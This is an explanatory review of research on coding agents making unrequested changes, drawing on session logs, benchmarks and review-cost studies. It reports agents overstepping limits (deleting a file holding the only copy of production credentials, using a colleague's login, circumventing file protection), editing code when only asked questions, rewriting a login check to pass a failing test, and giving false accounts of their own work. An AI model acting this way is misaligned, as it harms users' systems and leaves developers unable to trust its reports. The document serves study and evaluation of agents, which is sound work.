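The pushback rate is an imprecise measure of how often agents do something wrong, so it doesn't establish that they do so half the time. The researchers counted a message as pushback if the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, but their definition of a correction also covers users who change their own minds. One of their examples is "on second thought, skip the tests". The language model that sorted the messages was also right on only 79 of 100 hand-labelled examples. If all its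 errors went in one direction, the true share of responses followed by pushback could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

Tang and colleagues, whose command-line sessions came mostly from an earlier version of the same dataset, found only about 5 episodes of misalignment per 100 user messages in those sessions. They counted a series of objections to the same problem as one episode, dropped weakly supported episodes, and required that the problem had materially delayed the developer. Although the two teams studied overlapping logs, their figures differ by a factor of nine because they counted different things.

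#### How much of the agents' code people kept

Commits included 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote. The other 40.6% includes any lines that the agent replaced with better ones before the developer saw them. Developers kept 65.4% of the lines left when the agent finished, and changed or discarded the rest.

The discarded third doesn't measure how much code was unrequested. In the parse_date example, throwing out the edit to the settings file would lower the share of code kept, but so would throwing out a failed attempt at the date fix. Developers also ask for code they never mean to keep, such as a script to track down a bug. The share kept could be too high, because a developer who abandons everything the agent wrote makes no commit, and the session then never enters the dataset.

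#### Security by coding mode

Baumann and colleagues classify sessions by who wrote the committed code. They call a session vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of that code, whether or not the developer read it, and they found that such sessions were becoming more common. They then ran Semgrep, which scans code for patterns known to be risky, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent both contributed and 0.12 when the developer wrote everything.

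The difference is large, but the researchers did not assign people to coding modes at random. People may vibe-code different kinds of projects or take less care with them. In a third of the warnings, a project's automated build refers to an outside component by a label that the component's owner can later attach to different code. This is a weakness, but a less direct one than code that lets an attacker run commands. Semgrep's warnings also identify only potential problems, and nobody has confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. This evidence supports the critics who worried about unread code more than those who worried about overreach.

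The first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, gave noticeably different results.

| Measure | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Share of sessions using Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Turns with pushback or an interruption | 44% | About 50% |
| Agent-written lines that reached a commit | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Security warnings per line, vibe-coded relative to human-only | About 9 times | About 3.8 times |

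Users kept more of the code in the September data than in the April data, but they also objected more often. Agents may have improved in that time, but the mix of developers and tools also changed. Within the September data, pushback stayed roughly level from January to September, so its apparent rise between releases probably comes from the added projects or from differences in labelling. Many articles on vibe coding will probably quote the April figures, which describe a smaller and less varied group of users.

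### Whom and what the logs miss

Everyone in these datasets chose to make their sessions public, so they are probably early adopters who work on open projects. The datasets contain almost no private company code. SWE-chat has 589 users, and about 16% of its sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company that makes the recording tool. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger sample of 13 million sessions by 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from June 2026 alone. But it studied the load that agents place on computer systems, so it can't show whether the smaller datasets give a fair picture of users' complaints.

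A log also can't reveal a problem that the user missed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports that agents in SWE-chat gave of their own work with the records of what the agents had done. They marked any claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, whether or not a user had complained, and found at least one in 37% of the reports.

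Tang and colleagues counted only false reports that users had challenged, and labelled 1,221 episodes in SWE-chat, or about 21 per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues checked only one report from each session and still found false claims in 37 out of 100. Users evidently let many false claims pass, although the two teams used different standards and some of the claims were minor, such as a wrong count of to-do items.

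No one has done the same for unrequested changes. Tang and colleagues argue that their method captures overreach relatively well, because people who notice it tend to complain in the chat, whereas they may quietly fix a small bug themselves. That is plausible for edits people notice. But if an agent edits a settings file and leaves this out of its report, the user is less likely to notice either the edit or the omission.

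When users did challenge a false report, they sent about four more messages on average to settle the matter. The agent's recorded work took 12.7 minutes on average, with a median of 5.6, excluding the time users spent reading and typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. This shows annoyance during the session, but Yang and colleagues did not follow up on whether users later trusted agents less.

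### How typical the famous incidents were

Severe damage like that in the best-known incidents is very rare in these logs. The 11 hard-to-reverse cases amount to about one in 1,900 sessions. Replit's deletion of Lemkin's database might not count as hard to reverse, since a rollback restored the data. The typical overreach was much more like the complaints in the Cursor threads, in which an agent edited the code in response to a question or did more than the small job it was given, and the developer lost some time.

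The estimate is rough because it rests on few cases and on the judgment of one language model. In the 500-session comparison, the researchers report only that severe cases stayed below 2% of episodes under both models, which is consistent with a rate much higher than 0.07%. Public projects are also less likely than a company's private systems to give an agent access to a valuable live database. Developers may also be reluctant to publish logs of sessions in which an agent destroyed their work.

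A rare event can still happen often when enough people use agents. If the rate of one in 1,900 applied to the 13 million Copilot sessions that Liu and colleagues sampled, about 7,000 of them would have caused lasting damage. The true number could be far from this because Copilot's users and tasks differ from those in the logs. But even a much lower rate would regularly give journalists real disasters to report, while the great majority of developers who used an agent that month would have experienced nothing worse than an edit they had to undo.

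## Controlled tests of whether agents exceed a request

In an experiment, researchers decide what the request permits and set up the files themselves, so they can measure how often agents make unrequested changes, including those that developers never object to. In July 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review of security research, still listed only one paper that did this, the benchmark by Qu and colleagues, but others soon followed.

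### Scoring the cleanup task

The benchmark's main example is a request to tidy a folder of five files, one of which, .env.old, holds the only copy of a production system's credentials. Qu and colleagues gave this task to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, an open-source agent. Each agent left a different set of files behind, and three of the four deleted .env.old.

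A program scores each run against two lists of conditions. The first covers success, for example that the trash file scratch.tmp is gone. The second contains "traps", for example that .env.old is gone. A run counts as overeager if it sets off any trap, whether or not it completed the task. When Claude Code emptied the folder, it removed both trash files and set off three traps. To avoid missing anything, the researchers record the agent's commands and other tool calls, and compare the folder before and after the run.

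The full benchmark has 500 scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach. The researchers wrote 101 tasks and produced variants by changing the wording, the surrounding files, the traps and how clearly the prompt states its limits. They tested 15 combinations of the four agents and six language models in about 7,500 runs. On average, 10.8% of runs were overeager.

Each scenario had to distinguish a scripted cautious agent from a scripted reckless one, because a scenario in which even a careful agent set off every trap would be useless. This requirement screened out little in practice, as the researchers rejected only five of 505 candidates, all of them duplicates.

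In a sample of 50 runs, the scoring program flagged 25 as overeager. Human labelers agreed with 19 of those and flagged no others. The false alarms came from scenarios in which a file may change after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. These scenarios make up 3% of the benchmark but produced about 18% of Claude Code's overeager runs in one repeat, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

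Some of the remaining cases are open to interpretation. In one, the user asked the agent to fix a test that failed with the message "unauthorized". The agent found that the program's login check rejected everyone, and rewrote it to let everyone in. Qu and colleagues describe this as a strategic choice that the agent then rationalized, but the record of the run can't establish that. The agent could equally have botched the repair of code that was already broken.

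### What happens when the prompt states the limits

While building the benchmark, Qu and colleagues found that a prompt that spells out what the agent may touch can hide the behaviour they wanted to measure. They tested this on 76 tasks in Claude Code, each in two versions that were identical except for a passage headed "Scope of consent".

| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the passage | Overeager runs without it |
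|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1%, which the paper's abstract attributes simply to Claude Code, came from running Claude Code with GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The rise was smaller but still large with Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6.

The passage gives the agent explicit limits. Without it, the agent has to work out from the file names and the request that a backup of credentials isn't rubbish. Qu and colleagues conclude that agents match their actions to the text of the declaration instead of inferring the boundary. More simply, agents often obey stated limits but often guess badly when they have to infer them.

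This gives some support to the advice to "just write clearer instructions", since one added passage prevented most of the overreach in these 76 tasks. But the researchers had chosen the tasks by hand. In the 500 scenarios, where many other features also varied, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs when the prompt set no limits and still did so in 11.8% when the prompt said what was out of scope. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

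The advice also has the same weakness as rules files, since an owner who has forgotten what .env.old contains won't think to mention it.

A general request to preserve existing code can reduce unnecessary edits in small repairs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two tiny bugs in each of 400 short functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix. For one bug that needed a change to a single line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly extra checks and data handling that no test required. When the prompt also asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, average excess editing fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, on a scale where zero means no more editing than the smallest fix. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

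These models edited one function at a time, whereas an agent can work across a whole project. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites research on whole projects in which asking for minimal changes barely helped.

Outdated written instructions can cause unwanted changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose AGENTS.md file no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed. Codex CLI stopped doing this once the researchers added an instruction to follow the existing code. Claude Code never did it, with or without that instruction. Users who responded to overeager agents by writing more rules, as many did in Cursor, therefore have a reason to keep those rules up to date.

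### The model or the tool

Cursor's users disagreed about whether Claude 3.7 or the editor caused unrequested edits, partly because nobody had run the same tasks with the same model in different tools. Qu and colleagues ran that comparison, though without Cursor or Claude 3.7. They classify Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as agents that act by default, and OpenHands as one that asks before continuing. The first three overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and model, and OpenHands in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Sonnet 4.6, changing only the tool from OpenHands to Claude Code raised the rate from 1.1% to 27.7%.

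The 27.7% figure should be treated with caution because the paper's numbers for that combination are inconsistent. The appendix lists 14 critical violations, but it also lists 8.8% of the runs, or about 44 of 500, as containing at least one. The contrast between the two tools doesn't depend on this figure. With the two other models that both tools ran, Claude Code's rates were 11.8% and 12.8%, while OpenHands' were 0.2% and 4.5%.

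The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the contrast. The researchers had switched off confirmation prompts in all the agents, including OpenHands, so nobody could refuse a bad action. OpenHands might still have ended some runs with a question, but it completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than any other agent. An agent that often stopped to ask questions would probably have completed fewer.

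*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark by the same seven researchers, raises further doubts. It ran the four agents with five models, 500 times per combination, and counted 19.51% of the 10,000 runs as overeager. This time OpenHands had by far the highest average rate, 36.2%, compared with 11.2% to 16.1% for the other three. The reversal is clearest for Sonnet 4.6, which both benchmarks tested with all four agents.

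| Tool running Sonnet 4.6 | First benchmark | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Both benchmarks found that the tool mattered more than the model. In SNARE, the choice of tool explained 56% of the variation between tool-model combinations, the choice of model 21%, and interactions between the two 23%. GLM-5, for example, overstepped in 8% of runs in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenHands. Users who blamed Cursor, or its pairing with Claude 3.7, therefore had a reasonable case in principle. But a different tool overstepped least in each benchmark, so neither supports the conclusion that an agent designed to ask first will stay within its scope.

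### Why 19.51% is not an everyday rate

Much of the disagreement probably comes from scoring. The first benchmark counted only traps. SNARE also counts a run as overeager if the agent adds or deletes any file in the workspace, which Qu and colleagues acknowledge includes changes the user would have accepted. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to migrate an old database to a new structure, and success requires a migration script. Read literally, the rule penalizes an agent for creating that script. All four agents also copied live production credentials into files, which is worse, but a more careful agent that wrote a clean script might have failed too.

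Records kept during the runs show that traps alone went off in an average of about 1.6% to 6.5% of runs, depending on the stretch of testing. Most of the 19.51% therefore seems to come from the rule against adding or deleting files. An agent that habitually leaves notes or temporary scripts behind would do badly under that rule, which might explain the result for OpenHands, though the paper doesn't test that.

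SNARE also looks for situations in which agents fail. It sorts scenarios into 120 groups, by the kind of overreach and by how the prompt or the files express the user's permission. After each batch of ten runs, it updates an estimate of how often each group sets off traps, and uses the estimates to choose the next batch. If a group has set off a trap in *s* runs and not in *f* runs, SNARE draws a random number from the distribution

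$$\text{Beta}(1 + s,\; 1 + f)$$

and favours the groups with the highest draws. A group with many failures tends to draw high numbers, while one with few runs draws widely varying numbers and so still gets a chance. Each kind of overreach must receive at least 15 runs, which uses up 360 of the 500 and leaves 140 for the search. The share of runs that set off traps did not rise as testing went on, so this search probably added less to the total than the scoring did.

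The researchers also put pressure on the agent by adding one or two complications to every scenario, such as a claim that a demonstration starts in five minutes, a note that the request comes from a senior executive, or a tempting file that contains a key. One variant ends the request with "Feel free to clean up anything else". An agent that then deletes an old file may still set off a trap, although many people would say that the user had authorized the deletion.

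SNARE's researchers are clear that they report how often they could elicit the behaviour, not how common it is. The difference matters because the everyday rate depends on which situations come up:

$$r_{\text{everyday}} = \sum_s w_s \, r_s$$

Here *r*ₛ is the chance that an agent oversteps in situation *s*, and *w*ₛ is the share of everyday tasks in which that situation arises. A benchmark can estimate *r*ₛ, but its designers choose *w*ₛ. Suppose agents overstep in 20% of tempting situations and never otherwise. If one everyday task in 50 involves such a situation, agents overstep in 0.4% of everyday tasks. If half of them do, the rate is 10%. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and neither benchmark offers a way to measure the real one.

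### When users only ask questions

In the spring of 2025, Cursor users complained that agents edited code when asked only a question. Lim and Neo tested this more realistically by taking 100 real Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat and cutting each one off after a completed exchange. The model under test then continued the session for up to three more exchanges, while a language model played the user and supplied the results of the agent's tool calls. In this test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. A language model judge checked for edits made after the cut.

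Moonshot's Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. The gap between Kimi and GPT-5.6 Terra is too wide to be chance with samples of this size. In one session, the simulated user asked why the code had a silent fallback and whether this might create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed with the criticism, edited three files and added another change nobody had mentioned. In another session, the user asked whether something was feasible, and DeepSeek built it.

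Kimi's written reasoning in a third session suggests how this can happen. When the user asked whether there was a better way to handle a build, the model generated "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution" and eventually edited a file. That reading is often sensible, since people sometimes phrase requests as questions. But when it is doubtful, answering and offering to make the change would require only one more message from the user, while an unwanted edit has to be found and undone.

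The rates include some trivial edits. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions disagreed with three, and in all three the agent had changed only comments or documents. After weighting the sample to match the full set, Lim and Neo estimate that a person would agree with the judge on about 55% of the flagged sessions. If that share held for each model, the rates would be roughly 17%, 8% and 3%, though these figures are imprecise because only ten sessions were checked.

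In the other two tests, the models used a colleague's login credentials in 1% to 6% of sessions and tried to get around a file's protection in 87% to 94%. Across all three tests, the models' average overeagerness was between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score. Most sessions therefore involved little or no overreach, even though the researchers had steered them towards it.

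### A comparison with human developers

None of these tests shows whether people would do better. Goel and colleagues give a partial answer by applying the same measure to agents and people. They took 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI with 18 models, undid each block of changes separately, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they classed the block as unneeded.

On a set of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but 61% of the extra changes were tests and 13% were documentation. About 11% of the agents' blocks of program code were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. On a second set of longer tasks, 58% of the agents' extra edits were program code, but the share of unneeded code was again similar, at about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

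These results weaken the argument that large patches prove agents overreach, but they don't show that agents respect a request as well as people do. Under a stricter check that also covered the program's behavior on inputs outside the tests, the first comparison reversed, and agents fell 4.5 points behind developers. "Unneeded" also differs from "unrequested", and the Cursor user who objected to duplicate test files would count at least some of those extra tests as overreach. Of the agents' unneeded code blocks that the researchers probed, 89% changed what the program did, so a reviewer could not safely ignore them.

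### Why the tests and the logs give different rates

The logs that Tang and colleagues analysed contain about eight episodes of overreach per 100 sessions. The logs and the tests count different things, so it means little that this figure falls within the tests' range of 0.2% to 57.2% for different combinations of agent and model.

Nearly every test run gives the agent a chance to overstep, but a real session may not. A developer who asks for a new feature wants files to change, so an agent's tendency to treat questions as orders does no harm until the developer asks a question. Real sessions can also be much longer than tests, which gives the agent more chances to overstep. The number of chances could therefore raise or lower the figure from the logs.

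A test also counts forbidden actions that a real user would have missed or welcomed, which should make the log figure lower. Permission prompts should lower it further, because they let a developer refuse a deletion that the first benchmark, which switched prompts off, would have recorded.

The sessions in the logs go back to 2024, while the tests used models from 2025 and 2026, and none used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests can show that the behaviour people described in 2025 is real and reproducible in later models, but not how often those people encountered it at the time.

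## The cost of reviewing agent-written code

When agents write extra code, someone has to choose whether to read it. An edit that nobody requested takes up a reviewer's time even when it is harmless, because the reviewer has to check it to find that out.

### A three-line fix in a 90-line diff

Suppose the developer who asked an agent to fix parse_date submits the result as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it. Fixing the bug requires changing three lines, but the diff contains 90 changed lines.

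| Edit | Lines | What the colleague has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| parse_date accepts slashes | 3 | Does it read 03/04/2025 correctly? |
| New check in invoices.py | 12 | Did the old error catch any other bad input? |
| Changed default in the settings file | 2 | Which other programs rely on this default? |
| Renamed functions in dates.py | 40 | Does anything still use the old names? |
| New tests | 33 | Would they fail if the bug came back? |

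The diff doesn't distinguish what the developer asked for from what the agent needed to change and what it simply added. A rough model of the time the colleague needs is

$$T = c + rL + qk$$

where *c* is the time to understand the bug, *L* the number of changed lines, *r* the reading time per line, *k* the number of edits that the request doesn't explain, and *q* the time to work out the purpose of each. If *c* is 5 minutes, *r* is 6 seconds and *q* is 4 minutes, the fix alone takes a little over 5 minutes to review and the full diff takes 30. These values are invented, but with them most of the added time goes on the four unexplained edits and not on reading. The two-line change to the settings file could easily take longer to check than the 33 lines of tests.

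A pull request with several purposes is also awkward to accept in part. If the colleague likes the fix but distrusts the new default, they have to ask for another version and check that too. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), a review of how software projects are adapting to agents, cites earlier research in which people who merge code gave priority to small changes that were easy to integrate.

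*Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) argues that when an outsider's agent produces a large, plausible patch, reviewers spend the most effort reconstructing the problem and deciding whether the project should take on the change. The diff shows the final code but usually not the reasoning behind it, such as which attempts failed. An accurate summary from the agent would help, but Yang and colleagues found that agents' reports of their own work often contain false claims.

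A few unrequested changes can make a patch fail. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task that asked for one new option in a function that writes tables. A model working alone solved it in 24 lines. A system in which an AI reviewer and an AI critic question the main agent's work produced a 32-line patch. The reviewer had asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic did not dismiss this as out of scope. The main agent then added a new function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed tests that the shorter one had passed. The patches differed by only eight lines, so a person comparing their lengths would have seen little difference.

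### METR's randomized trial

In the spring of 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured how AI tools affected the time experienced programmers took to finish real work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 participants mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the combination users were complaining about on Cursor's forum at the time.

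1. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing in a project they already worked on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer completed the task, usually while recording their screen, and submitted a pull request.
4. After making any changes the project's reviewer asked for, the developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

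Defining the tasks before random assignment kept AI from appearing more productive just because it wrote longer code or split the work into more pull requests. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers in METR's study expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts in economics had forecast a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning 38%. METR later gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown.

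From screen recordings of 44 tasks, METR's researchers estimated that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they could use AI. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that comes to

$$0.09 \times 119 \approx 11 \text{ minutes}$$

or more than half as much as the 19 extra minutes. But the developers also spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting and sitting idle, so the slowdown can't simply be divided up this way. The 11 minutes also cover all AI output, and unrequested edits can account for only part of them.

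Unlike vibe coders, these developers reviewed the AI's code. Three-quarters said they read every line of it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. One complained that the AI "made some weird changes in other parts of the code" that took time to find and remove. Another said it failed to apply an edit and then changed random parts of the file. Becker and colleagues cite both remarks as evidence that the tools did worse in large, complex projects, which they consider one of five likely causes of the slowdown. They did not count how often such edits occurred.

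The researchers looked for signs that tasks had grown. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Those who said AI had led them to do more than they had planned were slowed down less than the others, so growing tasks probably don't explain the slowdown. Some of the growth was also the developers' choice rather than the result of overeager AI. One developer said that AI made tedious changes seem worth doing.

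The trial measured how long developers spent on each task, not how long their colleagues spent reviewing it. Developers spent about as much time on their work after review with AI as without it, and Becker and colleagues judged the pull requests to be of similar quality. In these projects, which had very high standards, developers probably bore most of the burden by cleaning up the AI's work before anyone else saw it.

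The result applies to a narrow setting. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. A beginner starting a small program might well have saved time with the same tools.

#### Why the 2026 follow-up is hard to interpret

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) published the raw results in February and called them an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. When they could use AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no effect.

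The main difficulty was that more developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. If AI halves the time needed for four of a developer's ten tasks but makes no difference to the other six, even a perfectly run trial will find no benefit when the developer withholds those four. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

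METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work for the study. Some participants found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR believes the tools probably sped developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates are likely too low.

The refusals suggest that developers had not broadly turned against AI tools. If they had, METR should have found it easier to recruit people to work without them.

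Self-reports are a poor substitute for a trial. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added than any other group, perhaps because they knew that participants in the 2025 trial had believed AI sped them up when it had slowed them down. The same caution applies to surveys in which developers say they spend more time on review or debugging because of AI.

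### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that adopted agents throughout. METR's trials couldn't show how adoption on that scale affects reviewers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

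| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

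The company coped mainly by having people review a smaller share. The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so the number of them rose by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{3.1 \times 0.32}{0.11} \approx 9$$

By the same arithmetic, the number that received a written comment from a person rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. People therefore carefully reviewed more code than before, but far less than they would have needed to review to keep the old standard at the new volume.

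He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. With three times as many pull requests, that would mean about five times as many left unmerged, some of which may have been awaiting a decision. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes declined slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but someone has to notice a fault before they can revert it, and people were reading less of the code. The researchers note that their measures also miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

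After the mandate, pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They did not need more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from reviewers having more to discuss or more work waiting, rather than from authors redoing their code.

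He and colleagues did not record which edits were unrequested. But the number of files changed per pull request stayed the same while the number of lines rose. If agents had often edited unrelated parts of the project, as in the parse_date example, the number of files should have risen too. An agent can still add unrequested code to a file it was supposed to edit, so this evidence is only suggestive.

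The company didn't assign AI tools at random, and other changes during those months contributed to the doubling. After allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. Most firms would probably gain less, because this company set no limits on AI spending and had many new projects. When developers started using AI, their output rose by about 44% in newer projects and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise was too small to rule out chance. The smaller rise in older projects fits METR's finding that AI tools did not help experts in mature code.

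#### From written code to released software

The difference between writing code and finishing software also appears across GitHub, where many projects keep their code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the user, and agents that work on their own. It compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier.

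Adopting all three kinds of tool raised commits by 180% but releases, the finished versions offered to users, by only 30%. For agents that work alongside the user, the researchers estimate that lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. They attribute the smaller gains at later stages to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products.

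Their model treats code and human effort as complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *Y* is finished output, *X* is code and *H* is human effort, all starting at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as 1 − 1/0.25. If the amount of code doubles and people work no more than before, output rises by about 21%. Even with unlimited code, it rises by only 26%.

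Demirer and colleagues did not measure hours of review, so they can't separate review from the other human work that precedes a release. To help identify who had adopted which tools, they used internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Wharton's Mack Institute and the Chicago AI Incubator, both academic bodies, helped fund the study. Commercial bias is less of a worry here than it would be for a vendor's claim that its tool saves review time, because the gap between commits and releases is unflattering to Microsoft's products.

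### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

If unrequested edits caused much of the trouble, we would expect reviewers to cite size or scope often when they reject agents' work. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents submitted to GitHub projects. The projects had merged 71% of them, and the researchers read 600 of the rejected ones to find out why they were rejected.

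- In 228 cases, the pull request closed without any meaningful response from a person.
- In 142, someone had already submitted the same change.
- In 99, the code failed the project's automated build or tests.
- In 24, the project didn't want the feature or found the changes excessive. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review".
- In 9, the agent misunderstood or failed to follow a reviewer's instructions.

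Most of the rest had faulty or incomplete code, had no real content or were no longer available. If we leave out the unavailable and unanswered pull requests, 334 have a visible reason for rejection. Unwanted features, excessive changes and ignored instructions account for 33 of these, or about 10%. Overreach alone must account for less, because a project can reject a feature that the agent's user asked for.

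Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked only at bug fixes. Of 326 fixes that projects had closed without merging, 22% addressed problems that another pull request had already solved, 18% failed tests and 15% were wrong or incomplete. None of the study's 12 categories covered size or scope. The study isn't independent confirmation, since both teams took their pull requests from the same public dataset. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which also used that dataset, found that the most common problem among 306 rejected fixes was that they were no longer relevant.

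*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reached a different conclusion. Nearly 40% of the agents' pull requests it studied combined several tasks, and "too large" was among the top three reasons for rejection. The findings may differ partly because researchers label cases differently. Alam and colleagues gave each pull request one main reason, so a patch that was both too large and failing its tests could be counted only as a test failure. Ehsani and colleagues classified the maintainer's complaint about having a lot to review under unwanted features.

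The 228 unanswered pull requests are harder to interpret. Some may have failed because of their size, since a maintainer can open a huge diff and give up on it without commenting. Unmerged pull requests tended to be only slightly larger than merged ones. Ehsani and colleagues' measure of the difference implies that a randomly chosen unmerged pull request would be larger than a randomly chosen merged one about 58 or 59% of the time, ignoring ties.

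A large pull request also isn't necessarily overreach. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* finds that agents tend to make extensive changes when given broad instructions, so the user may have authorized every edit.

### How open-source maintainers respond

The volunteers and staff who maintain open-source projects judge a patch by what the project wants, not by what the agent's user asked for. An agent can do exactly what its user asked and still produce a patch that the project never wanted or already has. Most of the 142 duplicates in Ehsani and colleagues' sample are of this kind. A quick search by the user might have prevented them, even though perfect obedience by the agents would not have.

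However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents received more comments. People may give agents easier jobs, as the study suggests for OpenAI's Codex, which could explain why He and colleagues found delays when they compared work by the same author and adjusted for size.

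Some maintainers save time by skipping some reviews. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Projects that skip reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of their reorganized code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the figures ranged from 8% to 14%. This pattern suggests that these maintainers focus on reviewing the agent-written code most likely to cause harm.

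Other projects seem less selective. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. If maintainers were choosing by risk, one would expect the opposite, because people with little ownership are less likely to notice when an agent has changed something it should have left alone.

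*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific AI users probably caused it. A project could therefore reduce the problem by agreeing on limits with those few people, without restricting everyone.

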